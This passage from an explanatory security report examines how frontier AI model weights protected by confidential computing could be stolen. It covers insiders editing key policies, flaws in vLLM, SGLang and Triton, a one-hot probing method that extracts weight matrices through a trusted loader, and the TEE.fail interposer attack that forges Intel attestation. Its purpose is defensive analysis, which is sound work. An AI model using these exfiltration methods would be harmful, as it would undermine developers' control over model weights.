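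Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment an "extremely fruitful target" for this reason. They cite Aumasson and Merino's 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference about programs for SGX, an earlier trusted execution environment from Intel. Developers downloaded the tools for building these programs from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone able to interfere with the network could have replaced the tools with infected versions. An attacker can also plant malware in the saved machine image that a developer uses to create new build servers.

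The finished program also contains a lot of third-party code, such as a base operating system image, a language interpreter and ready-made libraries. An attacker who corrupts one of these at its source does not need an insider at the AI developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image, adding only what the program needs and auditing whatever remains.

### Old versions that still get the key

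When a developer fixes a serious flaw in its program and takes the old version out of service, somebody also has to delete the old version's fingerprint from the policy. Otherwise, an attacker with a copy of the old program can start it on hardware that the policy accepts. The attestation is valid, so the key server sends the key, and the attacker uses the known flaw to run her own code inside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is a program running in a protected environment). Getting a copy of the old program is not difficult, because developers don't normally encrypt these programs.

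This route suits an insider because she only has to leave an outdated entry in the policy. Editing the policy normally leaves a record of who did it, but failing to remove an entry looks like any other oversight. Even a careful developer will be exposed for a while unless it interrupts the service. It can't replace the program on thousands of servers at once, so the policy has to accept both the flawed version and the fixed one during the update.

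### What Anthropic leaves to its compute providers

Memory encryption is meant to stop the cloud provider from reading what is in memory. In its June 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that the features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. In the meantime, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical data centre. Anthropic's loader runs in a separate virtual machine, which the hypervisor isolates from the rest of the system. A provider employee who controlled the hypervisor might therefore be able to read the decrypted weights without using the key server.

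Anthropic described the work as early research and said it was too soon to predict what product would come of it. NVIDIA's confidential mode already encrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU at the time, but Anthropic said that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing.

The risk depends on the provider's own controls, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic note are generally difficult for outsiders to verify. As an exception, they cite the security company NCC Group's 2023 review of AWS's claims about Nitro, the system its virtual machines are based on. AWS says it designed Nitro to prevent its operators from having any access, and it repeats the guarantee in its service terms. Even when a provider's staff can't log in to a customer's machine, administration interfaces usually still exist for shutting services down, duplicating them or changing their security settings.

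### Linwei Ding and Storm-0558

The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the prosecution's account of the case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Over the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

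A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the verdict in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and the judge later sentenced him to just under a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

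Ding, an employee with ordinary access, removed valuable AI secrets for most of a year. An employee with the right to edit a key policy would need far less time. The case is an imperfect guide to whether an insider could steal weights, which Ding did not take. Engineers have to read design documents to do their jobs, while hardly anyone needs to read a model's weights.

In October 2026, prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). This is only an allegation so far, and it does not concern model weights.

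The theft of a Microsoft signing key is closer to the danger at a key server. In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. It got in with login tokens (digital passes that identify a user to a service) that it had signed itself, using a key Microsoft created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

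Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped altogether after the procedure contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no system to warn staff that an active key was getting old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let it open government and business accounts too. A forgotten entry in a key policy would be dangerous in much the same way.

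Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, including that an insider stole it while Microsoft was creating it. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, the company still did not know how the group got it. The Board concluded that Microsoft lacked the logs to find out how or when the theft happened.

The stolen key signed logins and did not decrypt anything. But a cloud key service has to identify whoever asks to change a policy, so a thief who could forge an administrator's login might make the edit in the AWS example without an administrator's help. This is only a possibility, since the Board documented stolen email, not stolen encryption keys, but it is a good reason to keep the key server away from the company that hosts the model.

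### Replies to the insider problem

#### Approval by several people

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued for two-party control two years before the paper with Pattern Labs. Under this rule, nobody has standing access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted two-party control for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and said it was in the process of adopting it.

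Two-party control over the key policy would stop the lone administrator in the AWS example, as long as she can't switch the rule off herself. It would not stop two people who collude, or one intruder who controls two accounts. It also works only if the second person reviews the request.

Dividing the work between organisations also helps. In NVIDIA's model of responsibilities, a separate authority sets the policy for releasing the key and by default has no administrative rights over the host or the virtual machine, while the host's operator has no access to model keys. Neither can then get the weights alone by ordinary means, but an employee of the release authority could still get them with an accomplice who can reach the encrypted file.

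#### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. Others can then detect tampering by building the program themselves and comparing it with the published version. All three usual stages have to be reproducible: compiling the code, assembling the container image and packaging the result for the protected environment. If any stage is not, analysts can use specialised tools to compare the program with its source, or a third party can build the program and vouch for it.

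This is the best available defense against a compromised build system, but it doesn't protect against malicious source code, because every honest builder will reproduce the leak. Builders who all use the same infected compiler could also get matching results.

#### Logs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key server to decrypt weights. The log would show a request from an unusual account, and a good log would also show the policy edit that came before it. But a log only helps after the fact, and the owner can't recall a plaintext copy of the weights. A leaking program or a vulnerable old version of a program would also be hard to spot in the log, since both request the key much as a legitimate server does.

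Somebody has to keep the right logs and read them. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion, using a custom alert on a mailbox log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Logs also record which account or badge was used, which may not show who used it. According to Mint, prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be at the office.

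#### Keys kept offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server disconnected except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. A thief who took over an account while the key server was disconnected could not send it a request.

Keeping the key server offline protects a popular model less, because the operator needs the key each time it restarts a server or adds a new one. If that happens all day, the key server is hardly ever offline. Keeping it offline also does not protect against the person who connects it, or against a program that leaks after properly receiving the key.

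#### Independent key servers

In its post, Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers, but it doesn't specify whether one server could release the key alone or all would have to approve. If any one server can release the key, each extra server gives a thief another place to try. If the developer instead splits the key so that decryption requires every part, insiders at one organisation can't release it by themselves.

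Outside parties would also make it harder to sneak in a malicious program, but only if they examine the code themselves instead of accepting the fingerprint the developer sends them. They could all still miss a well-hidden flaw.

### How many people have to collude

Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not state how many insiders would have to collude, but the minimum can be worked out from what each person is able to do. The table gives this minimum, counting only people who knowingly take part and assuming that the hardware works and that one of them can get a copy of the encrypted file.

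| Arrangement | Fewest people who must collude | How they would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's key service, one administrator can edit the policy | One | Edit the policy |
| Cloud provider's key service, edits need two people | Two at the developer, or however many the provider's own controls require | Approve a bad edit, or bypass the policy from the provider's side |
| Developer's own key server, one administrator | One | Change the rules or the software |
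| Developer's own key server, changes need two people | Two | Approve a bad change |
| Key server inside the trusted execution environment, one build system | One, if a single person controls the build system | Add a leak after the review |
| The same, with independent reproducible builds | The author and every required reviewer, or the author alone if the reviewers miss the flaw | Put a leak in the source code |
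| Key split between independent organisations that also review the code | At least one in each organisation, or the author alone if every reviewer misses the flaw | Release every part of the key, or put a leak in the source code |

In Anthropic's interim design, one person at the compute provider who controls the hypervisor might be enough to obtain the weights in any of these arrangements. One employee is also enough if they can reach readable copies of the weights outside the system, such as training checkpoints.

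The arrangements in the lower half of the table cost more to build and run, but an insider needs a different and harder attack to defeat them. An administrator who can edit a policy alone needs only a few minutes, while a code author who has to hide a flaw from several reviewers and an independent builder needs skill and patience, and may have to wait for the next release.

An outside attacker has to take over enough administrators' accounts to release the key, but doesn't need the administrators to agree. Two administrators who share a login system and corporate network may be little harder to compromise than one. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 entered its corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of one engineer, whose company Microsoft had recently bought.

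## Flaws in the approved inference software

An attacker can also get the weights without an insider's help. If the program that serves the model has a serious bug, an attacker may be able to take control of it remotely by sending data that triggers the bug. By then the program has passed every check and holds the decrypted weights, so the attacker doesn't need to break the encryption.

### Why attestation does not help

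An approved program passes attestation even if it has an undiscovered bug or deliberately leaks the weights. The hardware measures the software as it starts, so the fingerprint stays the same if someone later takes over the running program.

An intruder who takes control of the approved program can do whatever the program can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the program must do only what inference requires with the decrypted weights, but the programmers must ensure this because the hardware does not. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the approved virtual machine can order the GPU to copy data out of its protected memory. The copy is encrypted on its way to the virtual machine, but an intruder already inside the virtual machine can still read it.

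The intruder may also be able to get the key. If the program leaves it in memory after decrypting the weights, the intruder can take it and then needs only a copy of the encrypted file. If the program has erased the key, the intruder might get it again by requesting a fresh attestation, which would still match. A well-designed key server would refuse a second request from a machine that has not restarted.

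Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in any software inside the protected environment endangers it, whether in the inference program, the Linux kernel or PyTorch, the library on which much AI software is built. They also warn about the small components that look up network addresses or talk to the key server, because an attacker who controls the host can pose as the server they contact and send them malformed replies.

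### Flaws found in vLLM, SGLang and Triton

vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source programs for serving large language models. Triton is NVIDIA's open-source inference server, which also runs other types of model. Researchers found serious flaws in all three in 2025 and 2026. Whether a flaw would also work inside a trusted execution environment depends mostly on how the attacker reaches the program. The judgements below follow from how the protection works, and do not come from tests.

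#### Ordinary requests

The hardest flaws to shield are those that customers can reach, since the server has to accept their requests. *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz, who said that any user with access to vLLM's API could crash the server and potentially run code in it. *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes another vLLM flaw, involving images. An error message revealed where the server kept data in memory, which cut the number of locations an attacker had to guess from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then use a bug in an image decoder to run code.

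Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws in Triton that starts with a minor information leak and could give an attacker full control of the server without a login. Wiz listed model theft among the possible results. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, published another Triton flaw from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. Its *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) says that an attacker could combine this flaw with others to run code with full administrator rights.

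Hardware-locked encryption would probably not have stopped any of these attacks, because a confidential virtual machine still has to pass requests to the program inside it. If customers' requests stay encrypted until they reach the protected environment, filters outside it cannot inspect them, which could make an attack harder to spot.

#### Ports meant for other machines

Serving software often opens network ports so that several machines or programs can share the work. Between March and July 2026, CERT/CC, a US government-sponsored centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, described more than a dozen flaws in SGLang, many of them in such ports. Two reported in March let an attacker run code without logging in when certain features were on. SGLang was reading incoming data in pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions that run when a program opens the data. In May,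 CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported another port with the same weakness, open to the internet by default.

The flaw that matters most to a weight thief was among six that CERT/CC published on 30 July. SGLang has a function that sends a model's weights to other machines. If the operator had not set any API keys, a remote attacker could use it to get all the weights without running any code of their own, because the approved program would send them.

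LMCache, an add-on that stores intermediate results for servers such as vLLM to reuse, had a similar problem in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), attackers could run code without logging in if the operator had given one of LMCache's components an address that other machines could reach.

CERT/CC's standard advice is to keep ports that accept commands without a login away from untrusted networks. That works on an ordinary server, where the operator trusts its own network, but all of a confidential virtual machine's traffic passes through a host that may be hostile. A cloud administrator who cannot read the weights from outside can therefore still send commands to such a port. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design gives the protected program only one predefined connection to the host,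 which would block most of these attacks. A developer who needs more connections, for instance to split a model across servers, has to encrypt each one and check who is at the other end.

#### Files the program loads

Attackers can exploit some flaws only if the operator loads a malicious model. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* describes a flaw in vLLM that let code in a model's files run when the server started. CERT/CC reported in April 2026 that a malicious model could also run code in SGLang.

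These flaws are mostly harmless when a developer serves only its own model on its own servers. They matter more inside a trusted execution environment, because the files arrive through storage that the host may control. The weights are encrypted, and standard encryption methods detect any change to them. But a model also comes with settings, templates and sometimes code. If the developer leaves those files unprotected, an attacker could swap them and have the approved program run whatever the replacements contain. The developer can prevent this by encrypting the whole package or by including the extra files in the program's fingerprint.

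#### How quickly fixes came

| Software | What an attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Triton, Wiz's chain of flaws | Take over the server without a login | August 2025 |
| Triton, Pwn2Own flaw | Run code with administrator rights, in combination with other flaws | Update issued |
| vLLM, November 2025 | Crash the server and potentially run code, with API access | Versions 0.10.2 and later affected when reported |
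| vLLM, image flaw | Run code | Version 0.14.1 |
| vLLM, model files | Run code as the server starts | Version 0.14.0 |
| SGLang, March 2026 | Run code without a login | Version 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, April 2026 | Run code through a malicious model | Apparently version 0.5.11 |
| SGLang, May 2026 | Run code or write files without a login | None when published |
| SGLang, 30 July 2026 | Run code, or copy all the weights if no API keys are set | None when published |
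| LMCache, October 2026 | Run code without a login | None when first reported, apparently version 0.5.6 since |

The two entries marked "apparently" are based on lists of affected versions. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists SGLang versions before 0.5.11 as vulnerable to the April flaw, and OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists LMCache versions before 0.5.6 as affected. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) lists every SGLang version up to 0.5.15 as affected by the flaw that exposed the weights.

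Wiz told NVIDIA about the Triton flaws in May 2025 (TechRepublic, *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*), and NVIDIA released its update at the start of August (Gülen, 2025, *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software*). That is a normal delay for this kind of software. The SGLang project was slower. CERT/CC contacted it about a set of flaws on 2 April 2026 and had received neither a reply nor a patch when it published them on 18 May. By late July, the maintainers had started to replace the pickle format that caused many of the problems.

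A fix also has to reach the servers. Red Hat includes vLLM in its products, and NVD was still adding links to Red Hat's security updates for the image flaw on 29 June, almost five months after the flaw became public.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the software that serves their largest models, so this record does not show that their servers have these flaws. It does suggest that serving software generally has many, partly because it is new, changes quickly and has to handle images, audio and traffic from other machines as well as text. RAND wants developers at SL5 to employ experts who look for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights. These experts will have to work faster as AI systems get better at finding them.

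### Anthropic's small trusted loader

Nobody can remove every bug from a large program, so Anthropic proposes a design in which only a small trusted loader handles the decrypted weights. Most of the code is in an ordinary inference server, which may change often.

Anthropic describes the loader as a "virtual accelerator". To the inference server, it looks like a chip that accepts signed programs and encrypted data and returns encrypted results. The loader does not need to know the model's architecture, which is partly why it can stay small.

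An attacker could exploit a flaw like the ones in vLLM to take over the inference server. If that server runs everything in one confidential virtual machine, this would expose the weights. In Anthropic's design, the attacker controls a machine that never had the weights or their key. They can send requests to the loader and may get answers from the model, but the loader will not run a program they wrote to copy the weights out. Anthropic claims that if the loader runs correctly, its confidentiality requirements hold "no matter what the rest of the system does".

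The attacker could still use the model in place until the developer notices. As a further check, Anthropic has suggested that the loader could run inference only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content.

#### What the loader must get right

The loader moves the problem into a much smaller program, which reviewers can examine far more thoroughly but must still trust with several jobs.

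- **Reading untrusted input.** Everything the loader receives comes from a server that an attacker may control. A bug in how it reads encrypted files or requests could let the attacker run code next to the weights. The loader's operating system and accelerator driver carry the same risk.
- **Talking to the key server.** If the loader fails to check whom it is talking to, an attacker on the host could intercept or alter the exchange. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a potentially devastating attack.
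- **Checking signatures.** The loader must reject unsigned programs, and also old signed ones in which the developer has since found a flaw. An insider who gets bad code signed defeats the check altogether.
- **Returning only answers.** The signed programs must not let the inference server see too much of the computation.

The last item is dangerous because a layer of a model multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights. If the inference server could choose the input to a single layer and read the result, it could send a list with a one in the first place and zeros everywhere else. The result would be the first column of the matrix. Repeating this for each place would give the server the whole matrix, using only signed programs. A signed program should therefore run the whole model and return only the final answer. Engineers who split the computation into smaller programs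 for speed would weaken the design without introducing an obvious bug.

Anthropic still has to trust its compute providers' hypervisors, though it notes that accelerators with their own root of trust would greatly reduce the number of components it must trust.

### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker who gets code running next to the weights still has to copy them out, and a developer can slow this down by limiting the servers' outgoing data rate. The time needed is the file size in bits divided by the connection speed. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

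| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |

The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the model's size in memory. On that assumption, even the strictest limit in the table gives the developer little more than a week.

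The limit has to apply to the combined output of all servers. A popular model runs on many machines, each with a full copy of the weights or a large part of one, and an attacker who can exploit a bug on one can probably exploit it on the rest. If 1,000 servers may each send 1 megabit per second, together they can send a terabyte in 2.2 hours. The attacker must also be unable to turn off the limit. A network device outside the server is enough against a remote intruder, but a dishonest administrator at the cloud company may control that device, so the protected environment would have to enforce the limit as well.

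#### Why customers make it harder

An isolated research system can have a very low output limit because it needs to send out little data. RAND's figure of 50 gigabytes a month for an isolated network would allow about 12 billion tokens of plain text, at roughly four bytes per token. That is plenty for a research team, but a busy public service might use it up within hours.

A single server that produces 10,000 tokens a second generates only about 0.3 megabits of text per second, which would fit under the strictest limit in the table. But services usually send answers in small pieces as the model writes them, and each piece carries addressing and formatting data and must be encrypted. At 200 bytes per token, the same server sends 16 megabits per second, enough to move a terabyte in under six days. Images and audio take up far more.

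An intruder who controls the serving program can also open customer accounts and have the server send pieces of the weights to those accounts in place of the model's replies. Both the amount of traffic and the customers would look normal to monitoring software. If replies are encrypted from the protected environment to the customer, nobody in between can check whether they contain text or weights. Limiting how much each account can receive would help, but an attacker with thousands of accounts can get around the limit.

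The loader is a better place for the limit, because it can return tokens without the formatting. A token from a vocabulary of up to 262,144 entries takes 18 bits, so a server producing 10,000 tokens a second sends 180 kilobits a second. Even if an intruder replaced every token with stolen data, one server would need about 17 months to send a terabyte. With 1,000 servers it would take about 12 hours, but customers would get no real answers during that time, so somebody would notice. If the intruder replaced only 1% of the tokens on those servers, it would take about seven weeks.

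## Forged proof of genuine hardware, as shown by TEE.fail

An attacker who finds no bug in the approved program can try to imitate the machine it runs on. The key server checks only a signature, so anyone who can produce a valid one can request the weights' key from an ordinary computer whose memory they can read. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, Synkhronix, showed how to do this for Intel's server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers extracted a signing key from a machine that counted as fully up to date under Intel's scheme.

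TEE.fail tests the attack on blockchain systems and on a platform for confidential AI programs, but not on a model's weights. Its implications for weights are therefore partly inferred, although most steps have a close precedent in the experiments.

### Equal data gives equal ciphertext

A server's main memory, DDR5 on current machines, sits on removable modules outside the processor. When a confidential virtual machine runs, the CPU encrypts what it writes to these modules and decrypts it on the way back. Intel and AMD both use the AES cipher in a mode whose output depends only on the key, the data and the physical address. For each 16-byte block,

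C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where P is the data, C the ciphertext, E the AES encryption, ⊕ a bit-by-bit combination, and T a value derived from the address. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice.

Someone watching the memory cannot decrypt C but can recognise it when it reappears. Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer in a block at a fixed address. The observer sees only two ciphertexts there, and once she has seen the program store a known "yes", she can read every later answer without learning the key.

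The dictionary works only for data with few possible values. A block of random key material can take 2^128 values, too many to list. Model weights are also a poor target, because at two bytes each, eight weights share a block, and a dictionary for one address does not work at the next. Although a timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels, the key is still the better target.

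Intel's earlier SGX design for PC processors was stronger because it varied T with every write, so the same data gave different ciphertext each time. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this variation when it moved SGX to servers, in order to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly for performance reasons.

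### The interposer and the access it needs

The researchers' interposer is a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot. It passes the digital signals through while an instrument called a logic analyzer records them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer from secondhand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with outdated analyzers not designed for the job.

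The TEE.fail setup records only one memory channel. Intel's TDX requires at least eight memory modules, which together have 16 channels, so most of the traffic bypasses the interposer. The researchers worked out which addresses belong to which module and modified the host's kernel to place the data they wanted on the channel they were watching. They also forced the CPU to send that data out to memory, and controlled the protected program's progress closely enough to match the recording to the program's steps.

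The attack therefore needs someone to open the server and fit the board, and someone to control the host's operating system. A dishonest cloud administrator already controls the operating system, and a thief who buys her own server can do both.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack at about 15 minutes. That is short enough to fit into one maintenance visit, though the figure presumably excludes preparation.

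### From one signature to Intel's approval

Intel's proof that a confidential virtual machine is genuine rests on a chain of signatures.

1. The CPU measures the virtual machine and reports the result to the Quoting Enclave, a small protected program from Intel.
2. The Quoting Enclave signs the report with its attestation key. Intel calls the signed result a quote.
3. A second Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, vouches for that attestation key by signing it with the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).
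4. Intel publishes a certificate for the PCK, which ties it to one physical machine and to the version of its firmware and security software.

Both SGX and TDX depend on step three. A thief with a machine's PCK can create an attestation key, certify it with the PCK, and use it to sign any report. Both of Intel's programs run in protected memory, so their data passes through the DDR5 modules as ciphertext.

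The PCK signs with an elliptic-curve scheme. For each signature, the program picks a fresh secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on the curve by it. The published signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where r comes from the multiplied point and

s = (z + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here z is a hash of the signed message, d the private key and n a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve for the private key:

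d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

The scheme is therefore safe only if k stays secret. To save time, the program first computes a table of small multiples of the point, then handles k a few bits at a time, fetching the matching table entry for each piece. If it took five bits at a time, the table would have 32 entries and a 256-bit k would need 52 lookups. The interposer records the ciphertext of each entry as the program fills the table, and again whenever the program fetches an entry. Matching the two sets of ciphertexts gives the pieces of k, and Chuang and colleagues recovered the PCK from one signing operation.

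Programmers defend such code against timing attacks by having it read the whole table each time, so the order of reads reveals nothing. That does not help here, because the code still has to write the result to memory, and the result's ciphertext still matches.

With the PCK, the researchers could use any computer to sign reports for a virtual machine that did not exist. They forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification as "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating. The key server's usual defence, refusing machines that lack the latest updates, would not have stopped this forgery.

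Sakurai notes that a machine's PCK changes whenever its security software moves to a new version, so a strict key server would reject a stolen key after the next round of updates. But a thief who still has the machine can extract the new key the same way.

#### AMD

AMD's attestation key fared better. Intel's scheme keeps its keys in main memory, where the interposer can observe the computations that use them, and AMD's does not. On a Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. They did this despite a new AMD feature that hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, since the feature has no effect on someone reading the memory bus. This exposes secrets inside the virtual machine, but it does not let the attacker forge AMD's attestations. (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes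 a separate software-only theft of the root secret behind that key on an older AMD generation.)

#### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two groups had already published related attacks on servers with the older DDR4 memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Memory | How it works | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | Records ciphertext and builds a dictionary | SGX attestation keys, in under 45 minutes |
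| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | DDR4 | Makes several addresses point to one place in memory | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix | DDR5 | Records ciphertext and builds a dictionary | Intel's PCK; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

Battering RAM is an active attack because its board alters the signals. In October 2025, Intel recommended a stronger memory mode, available from the fifth generation of its Xeon processors, that checks whether data has changed. This mode can help against Battering RAM but should not stop TEE.fail, which only records data from memory without changing it.

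### Combining the CPU's proof with the GPU's

A server that runs a model in NVIDIA's confidential mode must prove that both its CPU and its GPU are genuine. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the GPU's proof works. The checking software sends the GPU a nonce (a random number used once), and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it. The software then checks the report against NVIDIA's reference values.

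The nonce shows that the report is fresh, but not where the GPU is, because software on one computer can forward the request to a GPU in another and pass the answer back. The software inside the virtual machine that asks for the key must therefore establish the connection to the GPU. The CPU attests that this software is the approved version, which queries only the GPU attached to its virtual machine. For this reason, *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, uses the CPU as the trust anchor for the CPU and GPU together.

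Intel's attestation service collects independent evidence from the CPU and the GPU, checks the CPU's part itself and forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the virtual machine instead places the GPU's report in a field of the Intel quote that software can fill freely, so Intel's signature covers both.

Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, software from the company Phala for running ordinary programs inside TDX. After forging the CPU's half of the proof, they presented a genuine NVIDIA-signed GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one hosting programming notebooks and one a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's check while running with no protection.

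Nesting the GPU's report in the Intel quote would not have prevented this, because a thief who can sign Intel quotes can insert a borrowed report before signing. The nested design also repeats its attestation roughly every 72 minutes, but the thief can sign a new quote each time.

A stricter link between the chips would probably hinder the thief only slightly. If the GPU's report identified the virtual machine it was attached to, she could no longer use a report from a GPU in a stranger's computer. She could still plug a real GPU into her own fake machine. The GPU would correctly report that it was in confidential mode, but the weights would pass through the CPU's memory, which she can read. Nobody has published a test of this.

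### From a forged quote to a plaintext copy

For a thief who wants weights, the forged quote replaces step three of the lock, in which the hardware attests. Suppose a developer's key server releases the key to any up-to-date Intel machine that reports the approved fingerprint and a valid GPU. The thief needs four things besides the forged signature:

- the encrypted weights;
- the fingerprint of the approved program, which she can compute from a copy of the program;
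- a GPU report from a genuine GPU in confidential mode;
- a network connection to the key server.

The attacker puts the fingerprint in her forged quote, along with a public key whose private key she holds. The quote passes the key server's checks, so the server encrypts the weights' key with that public key. She recovers the key and decrypts the weights to plaintext on an ordinary computer.

The closest test of this last step comes from WireTap. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its transactions confidential, and received the secret seed that its machines share. The network released this master secret after checking a hardware attestation, as a key server does. Stealing weights would differ mainly in what the secret unlocks.

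How much an attacker gains from forged proof depends on how the developer releases the key. This is an inference from how each design works, since none of the researchers tried the attacks on a weight server.

| Key release | What the forger would need |
|---|---|
| To any up-to-date Intel machine | A PCK from any machine of an accepted type, including one she bought |
| Only to Intel machines on the developer's list | A PCK from a machine on the list |
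| To machines with AMD processors | An AMD attestation key, which TEE.fail did not obtain |
| Directly to the accelerator, bypassing the CPU | The accelerator's own attestation key, fixed at manufacture |

Blockchain networks are the most exposed to a forger with her own server, because many let anyone with a valid attestation join. A company that serves an AI model only on its own or rented servers can block this attack with little effort, because it normally knows which data centres run the model and has no reason to answer requests from anywhere else. A developer that lets customers run its encrypted weights on their own hardware has more difficulty, because it has to rely on attestation from machines it has never seen.

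#### Taking the key without forging anything

The equipment used for the forgery can also take secrets directly from a genuine protected program. Chuang and colleagues showed this on a Secret node by recovering the node's own private key from its enclave, which gave them the network's master key. They did not need the machine's PCK or attack Intel's Quoting Enclave, so they concluded that securing Intel's attestation programs would not be enough.

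A weight server has a similar secret, the private key that decrypts the key server's message. An attacker with an interposer on the approved server might recover this key while the virtual machine uses it, then decrypt a recording of the message. Secret's node also used a private key to receive a secret over the network. The method may not work on a key that a server uses only once, depending on how the encryption library computes with it, and nobody has published an attempt against a key server for weights. If the attack succeeded, there would be no false attestation for the developer to find.

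### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have done since

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this. In its 2025 notice, also titled *TEE.fail*, Intel listed the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeated that it considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. It had already declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, for WireTap and Battering RAM, on the grounds that it had described the limits of this memory encryption in 2021, including its lack of protection against tampering by someone with physical access. AMD took the same position on SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and ruled out mitigations.

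The manufacturers' position is consistent, since they built these features for data centres where the operator keeps strangers away from the machines. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the operator, and attestation does not show them whether a machine is in a guarded data centre. TEE.fail indicates that Intel's and AMD's current server processors do not meet RAND's SL4 condition that the protected environment withstand physical attack.

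A firmware update cannot fix the vulnerability either. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change how the memory encryption works, so affected servers will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

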